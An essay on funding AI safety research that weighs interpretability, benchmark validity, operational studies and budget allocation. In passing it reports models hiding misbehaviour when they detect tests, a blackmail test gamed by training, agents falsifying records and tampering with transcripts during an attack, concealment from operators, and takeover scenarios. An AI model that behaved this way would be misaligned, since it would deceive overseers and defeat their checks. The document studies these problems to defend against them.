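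The update also explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at a complete account of how neural networks work, now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

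Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it has an advantage and can measure progress by experiment.

Two leading company teams are putting less into complete explanations of how models work, so outside funders may have to pay for more of that work if they want it to continue. They should also take seriously that these teams, which have excellent access to frontier models, decided the work was producing useful results too slowly. A funder who backs it should ask for a demanding result on a real model within a year or two.

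### The perfect score that wasn't

Interpretability has already changed at least one important safety judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's misalignment tests, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recounts in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting the activation pattern that went with it, and the rate rose to 8%.

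The finding turned an apparently clean result into evidence of a remaining problem that nobody could have seen from the score alone. The 8% isn't necessarily the true rate either, because interfering with activations can affect behaviour in other ways. The finding didn't stop the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it gave the people judging the model a reason to put less trust in its best-looking score.

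A newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

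Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this. However, training rewards the descriptions only for being useful to the second copy, not for being true, so a fluent description could include invented details. A company that relied on the descriptions alone would be trusting one model's account of another. The researchers confirmed their audit findings with other methods.

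### Why a manager needs this too

Someone who holds the management view could object that this research is unnecessary, because a developer can test every new model from scratch, monitor it in use and fix whatever breaks without knowing why the model works.

That is reasonable for common, recoverable failures. It is less convincing for rare ones, because a developer can't run enough tests to see them, and for any failure that a model hides when it recognises a test. In both cases, the developer has to infer what will happen in situations the tests didn't cover, and needs a reason for that inference, even if it is only that similar models have behaved similarly before.

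Fixes for alignment failures may also fail to generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether fixes that AI agents developed on one model would work in other settings. The best ones also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Safety teams need this sort of evidence before they reuse an old fix. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models routinely get.

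Incident investigators also need to understand models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. As far as the reports show, nobody examined the main model's internals, even though some of its agents had been tampering with the transcripts investigators relied on.

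Part of the reason is that the tools are immature. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks carried out by agents. Developers could still prepare for the next case by saving activations from sessions that a monitor flags. Saving them for every session would probably cost too much, but developers could also save them for a small sample of ordinary sessions for comparison.

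### When one side gets all the money

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows what can happen when a team fixes failures without understanding them. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas similar to those in its tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in situations far from that training, much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

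A manager looking only at the blackmail test would have concluded that the problem was fixed. The patch removed the symptom but also made the test useless for finding the underlying fault. Anthropic discovered that the fault remained because it had other audits and because some of its staff were paid to ask why the original failure had happened. If a safety budget goes entirely to tests and fixes, nobody is assigned to investigate why failures happen.

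Funding only research on understanding models also carries a risk. In 2023, Nanda and several colleagues worked out how a tiny network added numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry. It first memorised its examples. Much later, it suddenly started answering new questions correctly. The researchers showed that the general method had been forming gradually before this improvement.

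Researchers tested one of the most complete explanations of how a network comes to generalise by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Deleting the parts that the explanation said mattered ruined the answers. But no company has reported changing a product because of this work, and nobody has found an equally complete account of anything a frontier model does. The work was good science and cost little, but a field that produced only such results would not help a safety team that must soon decide whether to release a model.

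A funder can avoid both outcomes without paying for two programmes. For example, a grant for a fix could also pay for checking whether the problem's cause exists in other models, and a grant for an explanation could name a monitor or test that the explanation should improve.

### Telling an explanation from a description

Interpretability papers often contain attractive diagrams and sensible-sounding labels, and a grantmaker who isn't a specialist can't easily tell whether they show understanding. The best sign of understanding is predictions made before the experiment. A research group could choose ten changes to a model's training, write down which ones will improve the model's behaviour on an audit the group has never run, and give the list to someone else to keep. A group that guessed by flipping coins would get eight or more right about 5% of the time and nine or more about 1% of the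 time.

If most changes help, a group predicting their effects could beat a coin flip by always predicting improvement, so its forecasts should have to beat that simple guess. Funders have reason to ask for this comparison, since OpenAI's forecasts of how GPT-5.4 would behave did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

The predictions should also cover what happens when researchers intervene on a model. Many researchers study "features", patterns of activity that seem to correspond to a concept, and they can turn a feature up to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict which features will have an effect. The team describes this result as preliminary. Still, predicting which intervention will work shows more understanding than labelling features afterwards.

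Funders can also commission blind tests, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another tries to find it without being told what it is. On a benchmark of this kind, AI agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that created the fault. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so passing these tests is a minimum requirement.

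It is just as important to compare an interpretability method with simpler ones. If a reviewer could have found the problem by reading the transcripts or asking the model, analysing the model's internals added little. The method should also work on a second model without months of readjustment, and its developers should be able to say under what conditions they expect it to fail.

By these standards, *Teaching Claude Why* is partway to an explanation. The paper describes the success of the advice chats as surprising, so the researchers can't have predicted it with much confidence. They then proposed that the chats worked by teaching reasons as well as correct answers, and expected documents about the constitution to work for the same reason. The documents did reduce misbehaviour. A harder test would be to predict, before training a model several times larger, which bad behaviours the documents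 will fail to reduce.

Universities could do much of this work. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' study trained each trial model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end processor, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained tools for popular open models. But universities lack access to frontier models' activations. A funder could pay an outside team to develop a method on open models and register its predictions, if a company agrees in advance to run the method on its own model and publish the score.

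## Correcting for a preference for what is easy to measure

A funder who asks for registered predictions and published scores gets better evidence about each grant, but also attracts proposals on questions people already know how to score. This can lead to streetlight bias, which means choosing research because it is easy to measure rather than because it matters most. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is.

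The bias can enter a portfolio without anyone intending it. A researcher with a public benchmark can run an experiment and write it up within months. Reviewers find a table of scores easier to judge than an argument about systems nobody has built. Companies need figures to publish beside a new model, and funders need something to show for last year's grants. Each of these choices is sensible, but together they shift funding towards problems that can already be scored.

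*The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by the theorist John Wentworth, illustrates this preference with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier topic and produces small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's work matters. Paper counts won't reveal the problem, because they can show that a topic is crowded but not why people chose it.

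### The charge from the solution side

Some people who hold the solution view make the harsher charge that researchers study present models because they can, while the hard part lies in later systems that could conceal their failures. Nate Soares of MIRI argued something close to this in July 2022. He expects AI systems' abilities to extend abruptly to many new domains while their good behaviour does not, and he asked whether each of the field's plans dealt with that moment. He objected, for example, that training an AI to be truthful assumes that people know how to keep a highly capable system pointed at any goal they choose. He thought that most newcomers were working on something else, that some were doing capabilities work "with a thin veneer of alignment research", and that the result would be "death by problem not assailed".

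Wentworth thinks researchers also turn away from hard problems. Another of his newcomers, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. In extreme cases the tampering would make problems undetectable, so the usual cycle of trying, checking and fixing would fail. She sees no way to start on this problem, so she returns to an easier version.

Neither post proves that most of the field works this way. Wentworth takes it as given, and most of Soares's dialogues are with imaginary versions of people whose plans he says he probably misunderstands. Soares also doesn't expect much more early evidence for his view, so an experiment on current models could hardly count against it. Since 2022, part of the hard problem has become easier to study. Models now recognise tests, and OpenAI's agents falsified records this summer, so researchers can study concealment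 in real systems, though only in the cases that somebody caught.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, worries more about commercial usefulness than measurability. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 post, he argues that safety researchers helped turn language models into products while calling the work alignment. One example is training models on human ratings, which he considers important to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, disputes that. More broadly, Ngo argues that people can describe almost any project as helping a little in some possible future, so such arguments do little to prevent self-deception. A panel that corrected only for measurability would miss this problem.

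### The reply, and an awkward example

The usual defence of measurable work is that researchers without feedback fool themselves. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues this from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activations into features, and judged progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild the original activations. It now thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing the features on practical tasks. For instance, it had expected detectors built from the features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't.

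This supports the case for feedback, but it is also an example of streetlight bias. In 2024 the team had a number to improve that was easy to calculate, but nobody knew what level of accuracy would make the features useful. An ambitious programme can therefore go astray by measuring the wrong thing as well as by measuring nothing.

The team currently judges a measure by whether success on it would make you believe you had come closer to your goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

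Not every successful group works this way. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic uses objective tasks as a final check but is wary of relying on them earlier. On one project, the team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before finding anything to measure. The team has early access to new frontier models, where interesting findings are easier to find, so other groups may need more structure.

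Under the post, one commenter complained that whole areas of the field don't even aim to solve misalignment. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. That argument, like the one for repeated testing, applies only to failures that people can see and survive.

### What safety benchmarks measure

In *Safetywashing*, the best-known evidence on the problem, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse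 order. For comparison, the ordinary tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising models that know more than their supervisors | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
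| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting tricks designed to get harmful answers | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They think researchers have a similar incentive to present capability work as safety when they apply for grants.

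A high correlation with capability suggests that a property will improve anyway as models get better, so a safety grant adds less, even if the property is important. The negative correlations are more useful to a funder because they identify problems that get worse as models become more capable. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that scored models at random would have a low correlation too.

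In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked models differently, and benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree more than benchmarks on the same subject. BBQ, a widely used bias test, behaved more like a reasoning test when scored by accuracy. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers were misusing part of BBQ as a safety measure. Two years later, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias score in commercial model releases.

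Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* R-Judge asks a model whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm scores agents by how much of a harmful task they complete, so an agent that tries the task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between the two tests among their first seven models, but it vanished when they had 18, so a panel should be suspicious of any pattern drawn from a handful of models.

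A sound benchmark can also stop measuring what it was designed to measure once developers optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This happened to Anthropic's blackmail test.

### Whether anyone else checked

Independent checks could catch some of these errors, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on training with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

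The pilot covers only ten papers, and Navaie coded them all alone. Its count of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 27.8% (95% confidence interval). It also probably understates how often somebody checks, because replications usually happen after publication, when the original paper can't cite them. A fuller study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is in progress. Until it is finished, the pilot is a good reason to budget for independent checks but a poor basis for ranking research areas.

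### A procedure for a grant panel

A panel can correct for streetlight bias without giving up on measurement. It could take these steps:

1. **Name the failure that matters.** "Poor alignment" is too vague. "An agent hides from its operators that it has left its test environment" is specific enough. Jha and colleagues similarly want researchers to separate the ideal of alignment from the proxies they use in experiments.
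2. **Write out the chain from the measure to the failure.** Each link should be a claim that could turn out to be false.
3. **Mark the weakest link.** Then check how much of the budget would go towards strengthening or testing it.
4. **Reserve a share for work with no ready metric.** The panel should do this before it scores any proposals, because otherwise the proposals with numbers will usually win. A fifth is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has good evidence for a particular figure.
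5. **Review the reserved work by other means.** Two outside readers, at least one of them sceptical, could write down what the researcher now understands that nobody understood before. The panel should count a clear account of why an approach fails as a result, so that Alice gets paid for hers.

The reserve needs protection from people who don't want anyone to check their work. Applicants should explain why no good measure exists, and renewal should depend on whether they have made the problem more precise.

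### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a university team asks for $500,000 to improve a lie detector for AI agents. All the figures here are invented. The detector scores 0.78 on a set of 1,000 transcripts, and the team promises to reach 0.90. Researchers had told the agent to lie in 600 of the transcripts.

The panel should first compare the detector's score with that of a program that always answers "lie". The team uses the same kind of score as R-Judge. If a share p of the transcripts contain lies, the program scores 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.75 when p is 0.6. The team's detector scores only slightly higher.

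The failure that matters is an agent going beyond its task and concealing it, with nobody stopping it. The panel lists the steps that lead to this failure and estimates how likely each one is, given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Link | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| The detector works on models and transcripts outside the benchmark | 80% |
| A detector of lies told on instruction also catches agents that conceal things unprompted | 30% |
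| It still works when agents know about it | 50% |
| Staff who get an alert stop the agent | 70% |

Multiplying these gives an 8.4% chance that the whole chain holds. If a better benchmark score raised the first link to 95%, the total would be only about 10%. Raising the second link from 30% to 50% instead would bring it to 14%. The estimates are guesses, but the third and fourth don't affect how the two improvements compare.

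The panel could therefore offer the same $500,000 on different terms. It could allot $200,000 to collecting real cases of unprompted concealment, perhaps including OpenAI's transcripts with falsified records if the company would share them. Another $50,000 could pay a separate group to test the detector on cases the team has never seen, leaving $250,000 for improving it. The team's progress reports would give the share of real concealment the detector catches and its rate of false alarms.

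For the third link, researchers can test whether today's agents evade a detector they know about, but nobody knows how to run that test for systems much better at hiding. The panel could pay a theorist from the reserve to work on that question. The fourth link depends on the company using the detector, so the panel should ask whether any company has agreed to act on the detector's alerts.

### The same bias in incident counts and audits

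People who hold the management view can make the same mistake, even though their measures come from systems in use. An incident count depends on how hard a company looks for incidents and on which harms have a victim, a date and a clear cause. If a regulator assigns staff according to that count, they will spend more time on break-ins and less on people who slowly become dependent on a chatbot.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks, while just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. An audit that checks a company against a list of past failures will have the same weakness.

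Pass rates also don't measure how often a problem arises or how much harm it does. In one example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones. After adjusting for how common each type of request is in a public collection of conversations, they estimated that the model would produce hateful content about six times as often as self-harm content. That estimate still doesn't rank the two by harm, because one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many insults.

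Audit scores can mislead in the same way. A company that fixes 36 of 40 audit findings on time can report a score of 90%, even if the four it left open all concern who has the power to stop a test. Auditors should therefore list the unresolved findings by severity beside the percentage.

Response times can also improve without making anything safer. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert is a good rule, but someone who wants to keep a test running can meet it by calling the alert false. A second person could recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts each month, and the company could publish how many dismissals were wrong.

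Managers can also set aside time for problems that have no measure yet. An auditor could spend a tenth of each visit without a checklist, reading randomly chosen transcripts and asking staff what worries them. Anything that keeps turning up could go on the next checklist.

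## Giving operational and social research its due

Reading transcripts without a checklist keeps a safety programme useful but rarely leads to a publication. The same is true of most operational work and of sociotechnical work, which is research on AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them.

### What the work involves

Tests go out of date. Strauss and colleagues point out that testers build benchmarks around failures they already know about, and that the next model has almost certainly seen the questions in training. Somebody has to write new questions and rerun older models on them to keep scores comparable. NIST plans to keep adding tests to its public evaluation programme, AITE, and to update the published results. It has also warned against assuming that early scores predict performance in real applications, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation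 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Reviewing flagged behaviour mostly means sorting through false alarms. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which contain something serious, and its monitor flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless sessions. Reviewers then get about 10,000 flags a day, or roughly 1,100 for every serious case. If each reviewer can read 100 flags a day, the company needs 100 reviewers. Halving the false alarms would free 50 of them, but few journals would publish an account of how a company did that.

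In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude to commit recruitment fraud, write malware and run social media bots in political influence campaigns. Staff who find such abuse have to close the accounts, look for others run by the same people, and work out how to recognise the next attempt.

Research in a hospital or school can show, for instance, whether doctors check a system's suggestions. Effects on institutions build up more slowly. A benefits appeals office might tighten its rules because AI tools have multiplied the number of appeals, which would make it harder for people who never used AI to appeal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the useful question about a system is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". In predictive policing, the communities that a system affects most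 have the least opportunity to correct it.

### Why people seeking a solution rank it low

People who expect research to solve alignment have understandable reasons to give this work low priority. It rarely produces general results. A finding about one hospital's chatbot may not hold at another hospital, or at the same one after an update, whereas theorists want claims that cover systems nobody has built yet. Researchers also get more credit for inventing methods than for maintaining them. Someone who invents a test gets a paper that others cite, while someone who keeps it working for five years might get a line in the acknowledgements.

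The data are usually private as well. Company logs can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation that could be evidence in a lawsuit, so Strauss and colleagues consider secrecy economically rational. When they wrote in 2025, even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users, covered only people using Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that build on Claude.

Finally, operational and social research can look like product support, and sometimes that's all it is. A supplier that fixes a confusing screen in a hospital system makes the system safer and easier to sell, so it doesn't need a grant for that work.

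### Three meanings of alignment

Reviewers also disagree about what the work is for. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals, which differ in what people are trying to align and what they want to align it with. The failures in the table are illustrative examples.

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a reference |
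| Social Judiciousness | A deployed system in its real setting | An outside standard of what is good for society | Pupils stop forming their own judgements |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of very advanced future AI | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

Much operational work serves Task Reliability, and most sociotechnical work serves Social Judiciousness. A reviewer who cares mainly about takeover may think both kinds of work are irrelevant or even harmful, because takeover is a danger from AI that is too competent, while many social harms come from AI that isn't competent enough.

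Flattery is a good example. Developers could give a chatbot better access to facts so that it can push back when a user is wrong. But a model that has more information about the world may also have more information about its own situation, which would help it deceive its overseers if it were misaligned. Developers could also train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, which would make users happier but might teach the model to hide its intentions.

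Jha and colleagues argue convincingly that such conflicts can happen, but they don't measure any. They suggest that researchers measure how often reducing invented facts also improves abilities useful for scheming. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. Until someone measures these conflicts, funders should ask about them project by project.

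In their introduction, Jha and colleagues call for separate reviewer pools and conferences for their three ideals. In their detailed recommendation, they ask only for separate submission tracks with matching reviewers at major conferences, and they caution against treating these ideals as the only ones.

Matching reviewers to papers makes sense, because someone who has only run benchmarks is badly placed to judge whether a classroom study recruited the right teachers. The evidence for separation is weaker. Jha and colleagues cite Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, as showing that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly cite their own side, but Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and deliberately left out citations. Across 6,442 papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, but 51% of authors with at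 least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields. Keywords are a loose measure, but many of these people could probably review for either side. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint tracks and mixed review panels.

Separate conferences would probably be worst for operational work, since a paper on responding to abuse belongs to neither community. They would also make conflicts between research goals harder to spot. If everyone who reviews a paper on reducing invented facts cares mainly about misinformation, nobody may ask whether the method makes deception easier. A shared conference with separate tracks would be better. Specialists could review each paper's methods, and one reviewer from another track could point out what the work might set back. This would add one review per paper.

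### One field evaluation, step by step

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) describes a six-stage method for evaluating AI where people use it. Its example is a school system worried about teachers and students relying too much on a chatbot.

1. Contextualize: Evaluators interview school leaders, teachers and the community about what matters to them. They turn the worry into a named concept, over-reliance, meaning that teachers and students might defer their own judgements to the chatbot.
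2. Identify: The evaluators decide what over-reliance would look like, such as teachers reviewing content less, and choose methods and scenarios that could reveal it.
3. Represent: They run trials with teachers from different schools, with different levels of seniority and experience of AI. They can also recruit people who don't use AI and give their answers extra weight. Automated tests can run alongside on the same scenarios.
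4. Compare: They record how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes, then compare this with quiz results, chatbot transcripts and what the teacher did next.
5. Learn: They discuss the findings with the participants and write them up in plain language for the people who have to make decisions.
6. Extend: They keep monitoring districts, schools, classrooms and individuals, without turning this into surveillance, and start again when circumstances change.

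The fourth stage needs the most care. A teacher who doesn't check a quiz may be relying too much on the chatbot, or may have learned that its quizzes are fine. Evaluators could tell the difference by planting errors in some quizzes and counting how many the teachers catch. They would correct any errors the teachers miss before students see the quizzes. They would also need comparable classrooms without the chatbot, because students' results change for many reasons.

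Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than automated testing, requires people from several disciplines and involves time-consuming protections for participants. They also think that many teams couldn't sustain it alone.

### What field testing has found

Schwartz and colleagues report no results from a real school. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the forum that is supposed to run such studies at scale, with standing panels of participants and paying sponsors. The forum's page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, lists no completed evaluations.

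The closest real example is ARIA, a NIST pilot. Three of the people behind CIRCLE helped write its plan. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Testers used them to ask about a TV series without hearing spoilers, or to plan a meal or a trip. Each task was a safe stand-in for something more serious. TV spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

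| Application | Prewritten prompts | People trying to break it | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because each row is a different application doing a different task. The prewritten prompts made the trip planner and the TV guide look safer than they were in normal use, but made the meal planner look riskier. One likely reason is that NIST wrote only three to eight prompts per task. The meal planner's prompts included a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which few ordinary users would make.

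Expert reviewers who read conversations from the same tests also rated the trip and meal planners as riskier than the people using them did. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for expert review, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update. These are example scores from a pilot of a measure NIST is still developing, so they are weak evidence of how risky the three products are. But they show that a short scripted test can overstate or understate risk.

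### Too much near-term work, too little practical work

Critics such as Nate Soares complain that the field spends too much effort on present systems, while Strauss and colleagues say that hardly anybody studies systems in use. Both can be right, because a study of a present model can have little to do with how people use it.

Medical research has good examples. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots answered 150 respiratory questions twice each, and reviewers scored the 900 answers. This kind of test is quick to run and easy to repeat. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) got closer to real conditions in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases, though still without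 patients.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on medical scenarios, both alone and when used by members of the public. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios. People using the same models did so in only about a third, no better than people who used whatever source they liked, so a benchmark of the models alone would have missed the problem.

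A funder can therefore respond to both complaints by moving money from new laboratory benchmarks to theory about future systems, field studies of current ones, or both. Moving money from theory to field studies would address one complaint but make the other worse.

### Extreme risks and ordinary quality control

A funder focused on extreme risks can reasonably object to paying for ordinary quality control. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix common faults, so a grant may only replace money they would have spent anyway.

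The usual reply is that the same staff, logs and routines detect both kinds of problem. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face after an alert about unusual account activity, which security teams look for whether or not AI is involved. A company without good logs or on-call staff would have discovered the attack later, or not at all.

But this reply works only when both problems leave traces in the same place. Records of whether teachers check quizzes wouldn't help anyone detect an agent attacking a server. Even shared monitoring can miss serious cases, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it took a model's claim to be in a simulation at face value. Reviewers clearing thousands of ordinary complaints may also dismiss the one strange case. And a routine doesn't help with an irrecoverable failure if it detects the problem only afterwards.

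A funder can test the claim by asking an applicant to plant a few serious cases among ordinary ones and count how many its reviewers find. If they find most, the logs and search tools are worth funding, though the company should still pay to fix its product. Classroom research will usually fail this test. A funder concerned only with extreme risks can reasonably turn it down, but education ministries and general research funders then need to pay for it.

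### Remedies and their costs

Data access would help this research most, and the engineering is probably the easy part. Strauss and colleagues note that common formats for recording what AI systems do already exist. They propose something like the rules for banks, which have to report suspicious transactions but can't be sued over reports made in good faith. Those rules also forbid banks to reveal that a report exists, which wouldn't suit researchers who need to publish. The main drawbacks are less privacy for users and, as with safe harbours for incident reports, less recourse for people with legal claims.

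Partnerships are quicker to arrange but depend on the company's consent. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans with the UK AI Security Institute to study how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive contexts. Schwartz and Waters propose recreating workplaces for paid panels, such as qualified nurses, which would avoid the need for private data. This protects patients but leaves out the conditions of real work, such as having six other patients to look after on a night shift.

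Career posts cost more than project grants and are harder to cancel. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a five-year post costs $1 million, more than four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average theory grant in 2025. Hospitals or school systems could share the cost through joint posts with universities, which would also give the researcher a reason to be on site. Universities would have to count a well-maintained test or a careful incident review towards promotion, or researchers in these posts would be unable to advance.

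Publication venues take fewer resources to provide. A conference could open a track for field reports, including studies that found no effect, and judge them on whether another team could use the findings. This would take up reviewers' time and probably attract many product case studies. Organisers could limit the case studies by requiring each report to disclose who paid for it, how many people used the system and what went wrong.

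Maintenance grants look small at first but add up. Suppose a funder has $1 million a year, and each test costs $500,000 to build and $100,000 a year to keep current. In the first year the funder can build two tests. In the second, maintaining them takes $200,000, which leaves enough to build only one more. Maintaining ten tests would take the whole budget. Eventually the funder has to retire some tests, and it should announce each retirement so that nobody keeps quoting scores from a test that no longer works.

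## Dividing a budget between the two views

A funder who retires one test to keep nine others current is already dividing a budget, usually without writing down the assumptions involved. The choice between solution work and management work depends mostly on four assumptions: how likely serious failures are to be small enough to learn from, how much worse an irrecoverable failure would be, how quickly extra money becomes less effective, and whether the two kinds of work depend on each other.

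### What makes a failure irrecoverable

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides a catastrophe into an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier that should have stopped it, and the loss of realistic ways to recover. This summer's attack on Hugging Face spread and got past several barriers, but everyone could still recover. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

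Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that nobody learns from an existential catastrophe, whatever causes it. Avoiding one therefore depends on learning enough beforehand in situations with lower stakes. The Apollo engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt because they had practised in conditions similar enough to the real thing. AI systems might be different because they could work against attempts to discover their motives.

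The chance of a warning also depends on how a takeover would happen. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly keep power spread out enough that no single AI could take over alone. A group of AI agents that could take over by coordinating is harder to rule out, since people may need some agents to restrain others. If many agents seek power separately over a long period, people have more time to notice and correct each case.

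Small failures also help only if somebody learns from them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. A funder can therefore estimate the chance that failures are recoverable in practice by multiplying the chance that serious failures would first appear in a small form by the chance that companies and governments would then act on them. If those chances are 90% and 80%, the result is 72%.

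### A simple model

Let q be that chance, m the share of the budget for management work, and W the weight on the irrecoverable case. In the model, management work helps only if failures are recoverable, and solution work helps only if they aren't.

The simplest version assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) defends this assumption for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. If a problem might take anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, going from $1 million to $2 million is about as likely to solve it as going from $100 million to $200 million.

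The funder then chooses m to maximise

q log(m) + (1 − q)W log(1 − m)

At the best split, the next dollar does as much good on either side, so q/m = (1 − q)W/(1 − m). Solving for m gives

m = q / (q + (1 − q)W)

With q = 0.7 and W = 1, management work gets 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3), or 70% of the budget. With q = 0.9 and W = 10, it gets 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%. So someone who is 90% confident that failures are recoverable can still have good reason to spend more than half the budget on solution work.

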